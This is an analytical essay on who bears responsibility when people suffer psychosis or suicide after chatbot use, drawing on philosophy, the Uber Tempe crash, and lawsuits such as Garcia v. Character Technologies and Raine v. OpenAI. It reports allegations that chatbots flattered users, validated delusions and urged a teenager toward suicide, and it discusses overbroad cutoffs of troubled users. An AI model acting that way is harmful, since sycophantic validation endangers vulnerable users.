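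The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and overconfidence among the causes, and the experts who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person. People were still responsible, because several of them could have acted differently. Cooper and colleagues also think people can trace such harms if they treat tracing as a technical task. For a chatbot, that would mean recording which model version produced each reply and who chose each setting, so researchers could later run the replay and ablation tests.

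A different problem arises if nobody did anything wrong. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that we can hold people responsible only for what they could control and knew enough about. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what it does, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that learn. He imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

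The gap seems smaller for chatbots, because a typical chatbot's model does not retrain itself during a conversation and the company can test each version before releasing it. The company could not have predicted the exact reply about the vans, but a test could have shown how often the model endorses such beliefs. Matthias himself allows that a seller might be responsible for failing to disclose a machine's dangers.

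Some of the gap probably remains. The first cases may have occurred before anyone had good reason to test for delusions, and some harms may develop over months in ways that a test of 20 or 40 turns can't reproduce. Matthias points out that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can share its cost through taxes or insurance. Injured people could then receive help without anyone having to find a culprit.

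### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had little control over the harm. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from a different tank and got it wrong. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters.

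The Therac-25's operators mostly escaped blame. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the overdoses. The operators also had little way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form when the press reports the harm before it has been investigated and a person seems to have had a chance to step in.

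Chatbot cases often meet both conditions. The nearest human is the user, who typed the messages and apparently could have closed the app, or a parent who could have taken the phone away. Elish wrote mainly about people who operate machines, so applying her idea to the person harmed is a stretch. But when a company responds to a death by saying the user misused its product, as OpenAI has done in court, it may be shifting blame in the same way if the user was too ill to have much control. Some of the mock jurors who learned that an AI cannot legally bear fault responded by assigning more of it to the victim.

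### The death in Tempe

A fatal crash in Arizona shows that an official finding of cause can differ from the decision about whom to punish. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a crash was imminent. It did not brake hard because Uber had designed it not to do so when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.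 Vasquez was looking down, and had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber had assessed safety risks poorly, supervised its operators badly, and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.
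- Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing of automated vehicles well enough.

Uber had also removed the second employee who used to ride in each car, switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, and rarely checked the footage from the camera that faced the operator. Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times without trouble.

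The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Prosecutors made the decisions about criminal blame. In March 2019, a county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the letter gave no reasons, and that her office had the case only because the county where the crash happened had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. Wamsley, in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019), quotes a law professor's warning that the letter did not exonerate the company. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family.

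Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that the show was playing on another phone. That account was never tested at trial because she pleaded guilty.

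Elish, writing before the final report and the plea, suggested that Vasquez might become a moral crumple zone. That seems only partly right. Hers is the only criminal conviction in these accounts, but she had real control and deserved some of the blame. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and Vasquez knew that Uber banned phone use in a moving car. However, the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber could have guarded against with a second employee or someone watching the camera.

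The NTSB addressed two of its six recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. None was about Vasquez, because punishing her would do little to stop the next operator from losing focus. The city of Tempe also removed a brick path near the crash site that seemed to encourage people to cross, although the NTSB had not listed it as a contributing factor.

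### Who can answer for isolation

Tempe changed the path without accepting blame for the death. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made a similar distinction in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment and can't find another she can afford within reach of her job. Her landlord, her employer and the rental agents have all followed the rules, and some have been kind to her. Young concludes that none of them is to blame for Sandy's risk of becoming homeless. But she thinks that everyone whose actions help sustain the housing system shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it.

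Isolation often arises in the same way. The 34-year-old man lost his job in an ordinary round of layoffs. Perhaps his closest friend had moved away for work and the council had closed the local sports hall to save money. Each of these decisions was defensible, and no single person or organisation made him lonely. There may therefore be no good answer to who is to blame for his isolation, but it still makes sense to ask who should reduce isolation like his.

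Young thought that people's share of this forward-looking responsibility depends on their power over the situation, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act together. By that standard, councils, health services and large employers have much of it. So does a companion-app company whose customers are mostly lonely, even if its product made none of them lonelier, because it profits from their loneliness and is in regular contact with them.

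Responsibility that everyone shares is easy to neglect. Young held that we may criticise people who don't take it up but shouldn't blame them. In the foreword to her book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who has a responsibility to act and does nothing for years eventually becomes blameworthy. Nussbaum seems right, at least where the task was specific. A health service that has the money and a duty to see teenagers within four weeks, but takes five months, has failed in that duty and can be made to explain itself. Nobody has such a duty toward a lonely man of 34 who hasn't asked for help, so in Bovens's terms there is no actor with an obligation and no forum to answer to.

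### Whether prior vulnerability excuses the company

After a user's death or breakdown, a company may point out that the user was already ill. Critics reply that this excuses a company that knew vulnerable people would use its product. By OpenAI's own estimate, hundreds of thousands of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With that many, an individual may be a surprise but the group is not. The owner of a swimming pool who knows that some visitors can't swim has more reason to hire a lifeguard, and can't defend herself after a drowning by saying that the victim was a poor swimmer. (Courts have a similar principle, the eggshell-plaintiff rule.)

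The best reply is that a company can know vulnerable people will use its product without being able to protect them. Vulnerable people also use cars, telephones and public libraries. A company may not be able to tell whether a user is delusional or writing a novel, and measures such as cutting off anyone who seems unwell would also take the chatbot away from people it helps, like the patients in the Danish records who had used one to understand their symptoms. If a company did what it reasonably could, it isn't at fault just because it knew about the risk.

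That reply protects only careful companies. If a company knew of the risk and could have taken an effective precaution with little burden on other users, the user's illness does not excuse its failure to do so. The illness may still show that he would have had the same breakdown that month without the chatbot, in which case the company may have been careless without causing this particular harm. It may also make him less responsible, since a person who is losing touch with reality has less control over what he does.

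### Whether companies answer because they are easy to find

Defenders of the companies argue that people hold companies to account because companies have names, addresses and money, while nobody examines the care that the user never received. A grieving family can sue a chatbot company, but not a waiting list or the user's isolation. There is some truth in this. The news articles that Hudon reviewed rarely mentioned other explanations for the harm, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to pay is one reason for choosing whom to hold responsible.

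The Tempe case only partly fits the complaint. Uber was identifiable and solvent, and it settled privately with the family, but prosecutors took an individual operator to court. A company's money makes it a better target for a claim but can also help it avoid a public judgment.

A company singled out because it is easy to find can still be at fault, just as a speeding driver is still guilty if the police stopped only her. An AI company is also often the only party whose decisions affect every user at once, which is a reason to hold it to account regardless of its wealth. But the complaint that it was singled out does justify a wider investigation. The NTSB report covered the operator, the company, the victim and the state government, partly because it wasn't trying to decide who should pay. A similar inquiry into a death after heavy chatbot use could examine the model, the product and the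 waiting list together.

### When each level should bear most of the accountability

These arguments suggest some conditions for deciding which level should bear most of the accountability:

- **The model**, if the harmful behaviour appears across different products and ordinary settings, its maker knew or should have known about it, and the companies using the model could not easily have detected or corrected it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would be a strong candidate if it harmed anyone, although OpenAI also ran the product.
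- **The deployment design**, if the same model behaves acceptably elsewhere, or if the company ignored the maker's warnings, sought out vulnerable users or left out a cheap safeguard. This includes a school that requires pupils to use an app without checking whether it is suitable for them.
- **The surrounding conditions**, if the harm would probably have happened at about the same time anyway and the chatbot's replies were harmless or even helpful. Someone then has to answer for the past only if a particular party had a duty to help and failed. Otherwise nobody is to blame, and the remaining responsibility is for changing the conditions.

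A case may meet more than one of these conditions. Causal shares can add up to more than 100%, but payments to a family can't exceed the total bill. A court or an insurer therefore has to choose a rule for dividing the bill, and measuring the causes can't determine which rule to choose.

Accountability may also differ between harms to the same person. Most of the accountability for the mania of the man who took psilocybin lies with the surrounding conditions, including his choice to take the drugs. The model bears much more of the accountability for the delay in his treatment, because it discouraged him from taking his medicine.

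## What courts have decided and what they require as proof

As of early December 2026, no jury seems to have decided whether a chatbot caused a user's death or breakdown. The best-known case ended in a settlement, dozens of others are at an early stage in San Francisco, and the most similar verdict concerns Instagram and YouTube. But judges have made some preliminary rulings, and the legal tests a jury would apply are mostly decades old.

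Suppose the 34-year-old man who worried about the vans gets well and sues the chatbot company in California. He has to prove that each part of his claim is more likely true than not. His isolation, lost sleep and stimulant use matter at nearly every step, though for different reasons.

### The steps of an injury claim

The first issue is duty, a legal obligation to take care not to harm someone. Companies usually owe this duty to the people who use their products, but courts have been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for failing to prevent a suicide. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the California Supreme Court decided that a church's counsellors had no duty to get psychiatric help for a suicidal young man they were advising. Hospitals do have such a duty toward patients in their custody. A user's isolation matters here if the company should have foreseen that isolated people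 would rely on its product.

He then has to show negligence or a defect. Negligence means the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Strict product liability requires only a defective product, even if the company was careful. California courts can find a design defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweighed its benefits. The company can't defend the design at this step by pointing to the man's lost sleep, because his tiredness didn't make the design any safer. If the company knew that many of its users would be tired or unwell, their condition may even count against the design.

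Causation is probably the hardest step. In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts divide it into general causation, whether an exposure can cause a harm at all, and specific causation, whether it did so in this person. A judge can exclude testimony from an expert whose method is unreliable. Some courts have used a doubling of risk as a rough threshold for specific causation, but nobody has measured the relative risk for heavy chatbot use. The man would therefore depend on his timeline, his chat log and a psychiatrist who could explain why the other causes, including the stimulant and the four hours of sleep, were not enough. The defence would rely mainly on these surrounding conditions.

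It isn't clear that a court would demand population studies in a case like his. Juries often decide that threats or harassment damaged someone's health without any population studies of threats. But psychosis has many known causes, so a judge might treat the claim more like one about a drug.

California juries decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only cause. Judges usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the test normally includes the but-for test. They can leave out that sentence when two causes were each enough alone, as when an arsonist and lightning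 start separate fires that would each have burned down the same house.

If he had died by suicide, his family would face a further obstacle, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. Under Tate v. Canonica, a 1960 California appeal decision, a negligent defendant may be liable only if it produced a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die. Earlier suicidal thoughts can help the defendant by suggesting that the impulse came from somewhere else, but they can also help the family by making the death easier to foresee if the user had told the chatbot about them.

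Courts have sometimes accepted that words alone caused a suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. But this was a criminal case against a person who knew what she was doing.

Under the eggshell-plaintiff rule, a defendant is liable for the full injury it causes, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. A careless driver who fractures a man's unusually thin skull pays for the fracture, even if most people would have had only a headache. Likewise, a chatbot company can't avoid liability by showing that a user with no predisposition to psychosis would have been fine. But the plaintiff must still prove fault and causation, and he can't recover for an illness he already had. If he was mildly paranoid before the conversations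 and severely paranoid afterwards, he can recover only for the worsening.

The last step is comparative fault, in which the jury divides responsibility by percentage. California reduces an award by the claimant's share, however large. Since 2023, Florida has barred most claimants who were more than half at fault. Only people and organisations can be at fault, so a jury can assign a share to a careless doctor but not to loneliness or a genetic predisposition. The company has to raise those conditions at an earlier step, to argue that the claimant would have fallen ill anyway or that the company made him only somewhat worse.

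Suppose the jury in a negligence case values the man's medical bills and lost wages at $1 million and his suffering at $2 million. It assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 25% to him, and 15% to a doctor who prescribed the stimulant carelessly. California law makes the company pay the doctor's share of the financial losses as well as its own, so it owes 75% of $1 million, or $750,000. For suffering, it owes only its own 60% of $2 million, or $1.2 million. The total is $1.95 million, and the company can try to recover the doctor's share from the doctor.

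### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued its two founders and Google. The *Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations. The court had to assume they were true because the companies were asking it to dismiss the case before any evidence had come in.

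According to Garcia, Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on Game of Thrones, and some of their replies were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and had left his school's junior varsity basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, told the character he loved that he could come home to her, and received a reply urging him to do so. He died by suicide moments later.

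If the allegations are true, the therapist's mistake matters for other cases too, because it shows that clinicians can blame the wrong product in their notes, as well as omit the chatbot.

In May 2025 the court let most of the claims go ahead. In Florida, a defendant usually has a duty to prevent a suicide because it had custody of the person, and the court agreed that the companies never had custody of Sewell. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they are in a position to control. The court relied on this second duty, since Garcia had alleged that the companies knew about the risks before releasing the app.

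Family circumstances came up in the failure-to-warn claim because a warning can only prevent harm if someone would have acted on it. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged any history of monitoring her son's technology, using parental controls or reading software warnings. The court knew of no authority requiring her to allege that, and accepted her statement that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers. At trial, the company could still have asked how closely the family supervised him.

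The companies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what the characters write. The court allowed the companies to raise their users' rights, but said it was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech.

### Design defects and expression

In the most influential part of the order, the court treated Character.AI as a product, but only for claims that arose from defects in the app's design and not from ideas or expressions within it. Courts generally don't apply product liability to ideas or words, so a publisher isn't strictly liable for what a book inspires. The alleged design defects the court cited included the app's failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful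 conversations were possible only because of those defects.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that an app can't be defective for failing to check ages if the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring such checks. The US Supreme Court weakened that last point in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. But the ruling didn't settle whether a state can require them for chatbots in general.

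Goldman seems right about some features and wrong about others. An age check, a reporting button or a session limit works the same way whatever the characters write, so a jury could judge it without judging any particular sentence. Mannerisms, such as a character writing "Uhm" to seem nervous or insisting that it is a real person, exist only in the words, and the court counted both as design. Sycophancy is even harder to classify, because it results from training choices but appears only in what the model writes. Replay and ablation tests could show how much of the harmful output disappears when a company changes one feature, though they can't establish whether the remaining output is protected speech.

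### The claim against Google

Courts have come closest to separating the maker of a model from the maker of the app in Garcia's claim against Google. In Florida, the manufacturer of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The manufacturer is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

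Garcia alleged that Google engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised chips. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida said that Google would not be a component maker merely because the app used technology similar to Google's published work, but that Garcia had alleged more than that. It also let her argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI, because Google employees had raised concerns that users might read too much into such a model's words.

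Goldman worries that any company offering a model for others to build on could now be strictly liable for every harm in every app. He thinks model makers would respond by no longer offering their models to others. The order doesn't go that far, since it required either a defective component or substantial participation in the integration. But if a court decided that a tendency to endorse delusions was a defect in the model itself, the model maker could be liable even if it had never seen the app. The study-app company in the earlier example might then share liability with the firm that trained its model.

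None of this was tested, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on terms they did not disclose. Goldman had expected the judge to revisit many of these questions once there was evidence, but because of the settlement she never did. The order therefore doesn't show whether a family can prove what it is allowed to allege.

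### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists the claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines allege that ChatGPT became Adam's confidant and therapist. They also say OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations because it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the strict liability claim uses the test of what an ordinary customer would expect.

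The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

The six-to-one ratio of suicide mentions doesn't measure encouragement, because a chatbot also mentions suicide when it gives the number of a suicide helpline, and its replies are often much longer than the user's messages. The flags don't show what ChatGPT did to Adam, but if the allegation is true, they are good evidence that OpenAI had the information it needed to step in. That is relevant to negligence and to whether the death was foreseeable.

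OpenAI answered in November 2025. It denied causing the death and said that, to the extent there was a cause, Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed. Its other points each fit one of the legal steps:

- Its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. This is an argument about comparative fault, and perhaps about whether the use was foreseeable.
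- Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. This goes to causation, because it suggests that he might have died anyway. The family can reply with the eggshell rule, but only if they first show that ChatGPT made a difference.
- He had said he was taking a higher dose of a medicine that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. This offers a rival cause.
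- ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This goes to whether the product was defective or the company careless.

Neither OpenAI's figure of 100 nor the family's 1,275 shows what the other replies were like or how he responded to them, so a jury would need the complete log. The misuse argument seems weak against a 16-year-old boy if OpenAI knew that suicidal teenagers used the product. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious problem for the family because they are evidence of a risk that existed without ChatGPT.

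### The coordinated California cases

San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) brought together 12 suits against OpenAI, including Raine, on 3 February under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). This kind of proceeding lets one California judge manage related cases before trial. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also halted most activity in the cases until a new judge took over. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

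The main dispute so far is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims would fail and the families would have to prove negligence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the suits as an attempt to apply traditional product theories to a new technology. A ruling would affect what the families must prove about OpenAI's conduct, but both kinds of claim require proof of causation.

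In the petition that led to the order, lawyers for seven of the original plaintiffs attributed the harm mostly to deployment design and partly to the model. Their list of defects included a persistent memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure to keep a conversation going, and constant availability. They also wrote that all the cases involved the same version of the product, which Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* identifies as GPT-4o. If tests show a fault in GPT-4o, the families can use the same evidence of the defect in every case. Specific causation still needs separate evidence in each case, because each user had a different life.

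The newer cases vary widely. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias Habib, a religious 15-year-old from Lebanon who liked art and photography. His father says that ChatGPT persuaded him that someone of his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Focal News adds that the family had never worried about his use of ChatGPT. If a medical history supports that account, OpenAI will have fewer other possible causes to cite than in Adam's case. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habib family's suit and two others, on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, and described the three as concerning a death and harms to mental health. A surviving plaintiff can testify about how the replies affected her, which no log can show, but she may not know what would have happened without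 them.

One murder-suicide has led to lawsuits in two courts. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate's case is among the state cases in San Francisco, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to wait for the state case, but he refused in April, citing "substantial doubt" that it would resolve everything. According to the Daily Journal (2026), the state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and the federal case on whether it contributed to the suicide. A jury could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other, since Soelberg might have killed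 himself because he had just killed his mother, or for reasons that had little to do with his belief about her.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The closest a jury has come to deciding this question is in a lawsuit over social media. A young woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, sued over harm she said Instagram and YouTube had done to her as a child. She argued that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had addicted her, and that the addiction had worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. MLex reports that Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial began in early February 2026.

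The defence relied heavily on the conditions around K.G.M. According to the Daily Journal, the companies pointed to verbal and physical abuse by her mother, her father's departure when she was three, and other events before she first used YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that they also stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. K.G.M. testified that the apps had damaged her self-worth and drawn her away from friends and family.

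The jury found for K.G.M. on 25 March 2026 and awarded her $6 million. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) required jurors to decide first whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and then whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." They answered yes to both, and gave the same answers about YouTube. They didn't have to find that the apps were the main cause, so Meta's comment after the verdict, that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", doesn't address the question they had to decide.

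Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and that two consistently disagreed with the rest. The jurors divided responsibility, not causation, between the companies, giving Meta 70% and YouTube 30%.

California law generally lets defendants ask a jury to assign part of the fault to people who are not on trial. Jurors used the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* to assign a percentage to each party it listed. The two companies' shares added up to 100%, so nobody else received any, including her parents and the two companies that had settled. The jurors may still have thought her home life was harmful. They may have seen it as a reason she was vulnerable, which would not excuse the companies, or they may have had no option to assign her parents a share.

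The companies asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, but the judge refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July. Even if the verdict stands, it doesn't bind other juries, and MLex counted eight more test trials ahead in Los Angeles.

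The K.G.M. verdict is good evidence that a jury can hear about a troubled childhood and still hold a technology company liable, but a chatbot case would differ in at least one important way. Fortune (2026) reports that the jurors were told to ignore the content of what K.G.M. saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects companies from liability for what other people post. A jury could set that content aside and still judge autoplay. In most chatbot cases, the family is complaining about the replies, which the company's own system wrote. That may make Section 230 a weaker defence for chatbot companies, but it also makes the free speech argument more central to the case.

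### Why state attorneys general sue over deception

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about products that were in fact harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

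An attorney general who sues a company for deception generally has to show that it misled consumers about something that mattered to them, though the details differ by state. The state can then seek penalties and a court order without proving that any particular person was injured or that the product caused the injury, which is the hardest step in a family's case. The complaints still cite suicides and delusions, mainly as evidence that the company's safety claims were false.

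The Garcia order shows how much the legal requirements depend on who is suing. Garcia also sued under Florida's law against deceptive practices, but as a private person seeking damages, she had to allege that the deception caused actual harm. A state seeking penalties usually doesn't have to show such harm.

The conditions around the user are a much weaker defence in such a case. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and tests showed that it often encouraged teenagers' delusions, the claim could be misleading even if every teenager who later fell ill would have fallen ill anyway. Replay tests would be useful evidence because they measure what the system does, regardless of anyone's medical history. The states would still have to prove what OpenAI said and what consumers took it to mean, and a company can argue that "safe" didn't mean free of all risk.

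Even if a state wins, these suits therefore can't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to a particular suicide. Penalties paid to a state also don't compensate the families. But the suits could make internal documents and test results public, and families might then use them to show that the company knew about a risk.

### Rules that make proof easier

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is one of two new laws that change what a claimant has to overcome. It prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is the legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap.

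AB 316 doesn't shift the burden of proof. It removes one defence and leaves the others, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The man with the vans would still have to prove every step of his claim. OpenAI could also still make its main arguments in Raine, because they concern Adam's conduct and history rather than the model's independence.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers damage to psychological health if doctors recognise the condition, so psychosis could qualify but loneliness alone would not. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court must presume some of these in certain situations:

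- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely.

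The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a man in Germany proves that a defect led a chatbot to endorse delusions, and that he developed a delusion it had endorsed. A court might presume that the defect caused his illness. The company could then bring evidence of heavy drug use and lost sleep, like that in Shah and Morrin's case report. These conditions would be as relevant as in California, but the company would have to prove that they explained the illness. When the evidence is evenly balanced, as it often will be, the burden of proof could decide the case.

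The directive also lets a court reduce the man's compensation if he was partly to blame, but not because a third party, such as a negligent doctor, contributed to the harm.

Some of the American difficulty remains under the directive. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the content of e-books, for example. A company could argue that a chatbot's replies are also information. The families would probably answer that the defect is in the software that produced the replies, and a European court would then have to make much the same distinction between software and content as the Florida court did.

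### What no court has decided

Several of the questions that matter most for attribution still seem to be open:

- **Whether a conversation with a chatbot can cause psychosis or suicide in the legal sense.** No court appears to have ruled after a trial on the expert evidence for general causation. A judge could exclude that evidence and end many cases at once.
- **Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech.** The Garcia order left this open. It is now in dispute in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, where Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a victim's widow arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct.
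- **How much a company has to foresee.** In the same litigation, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court that accepted this about an attack on strangers might still decide differently about a user who had told the chatbot he was suicidal.
- **Whether a user's suicide breaks the chain of causation** when the chatbot is alleged to have encouraged it.
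- **How to divide fault** between a model maker, an app company, a user who was ill at the time, and a parent or doctor who missed the signs.

Other judges would not be bound on these points until an appeals court ruled on them, and appeals usually come only after a trial or a final ruling. Companies can also settle before then, as Character Technologies and Google did. A settlement may be the best outcome for a family, but the next family to sue has to argue the same questions again.

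## How blaming the wrong level distorts safety priorities

Companies and legislators are already changing chatbots without waiting for the courts, and what they change depends on what they think causes the harm. They can mistakenly blame the model for harm that came mostly from a person's circumstances, or blame the circumstances for harm the model caused.

### What each error costs

Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot drove a man to psychosis, when a week of drugs and almost no sleep would have made him ill on the same day without it. The company responds by making its chatbot end any conversation in which a user mentions strange beliefs or low mood. The next man who takes the same drugs still falls ill. The change also cuts off people who found the chatbot useful, and some of them move to an app with fewer safeguards. A legislator who thinks the company has solved the problem has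 less reason to fund a clinic.

Ambrose (2026), who writes for a technology think tank, sees a version of this error among the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills that American state legislators have introduced. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose argues that many copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and narrow safeguards against documented harms.

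Suppose the chatbot caused most of the harm, but the company persuades everyone that its users were already ill. Nobody changes the model, and everyone who uses it remains exposed. In the invented four-cell table, a sycophantic chatbot adds 70 cases of psychosis a year per million isolated users, or 840 a year if 12 million isolated people use it. If an easy change to the model would halve the effect, each month of delay leads to 35 more cases.

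The harm from wrongly blaming the model is harder to see. When someone gets worse because a helpful chatbot stopped talking to him, there is probably no chat log or lawsuit to show it, as there may be when someone becomes deluded after weeks of validating replies.

### Why the largest cause may not be the first thing to fix

In that table, 100 cases occur among a million people who are isolated and use a sycophantic chatbot. Ending the isolation would prevent 80 of them, and removing the chatbot's effect would prevent 70, so isolation is the larger cause. But there is no quick way to end isolation. A befriending programme might reach 2% of these people, whereas a change to the model reaches every user at once, even if it removes only half of the chatbot's effect.

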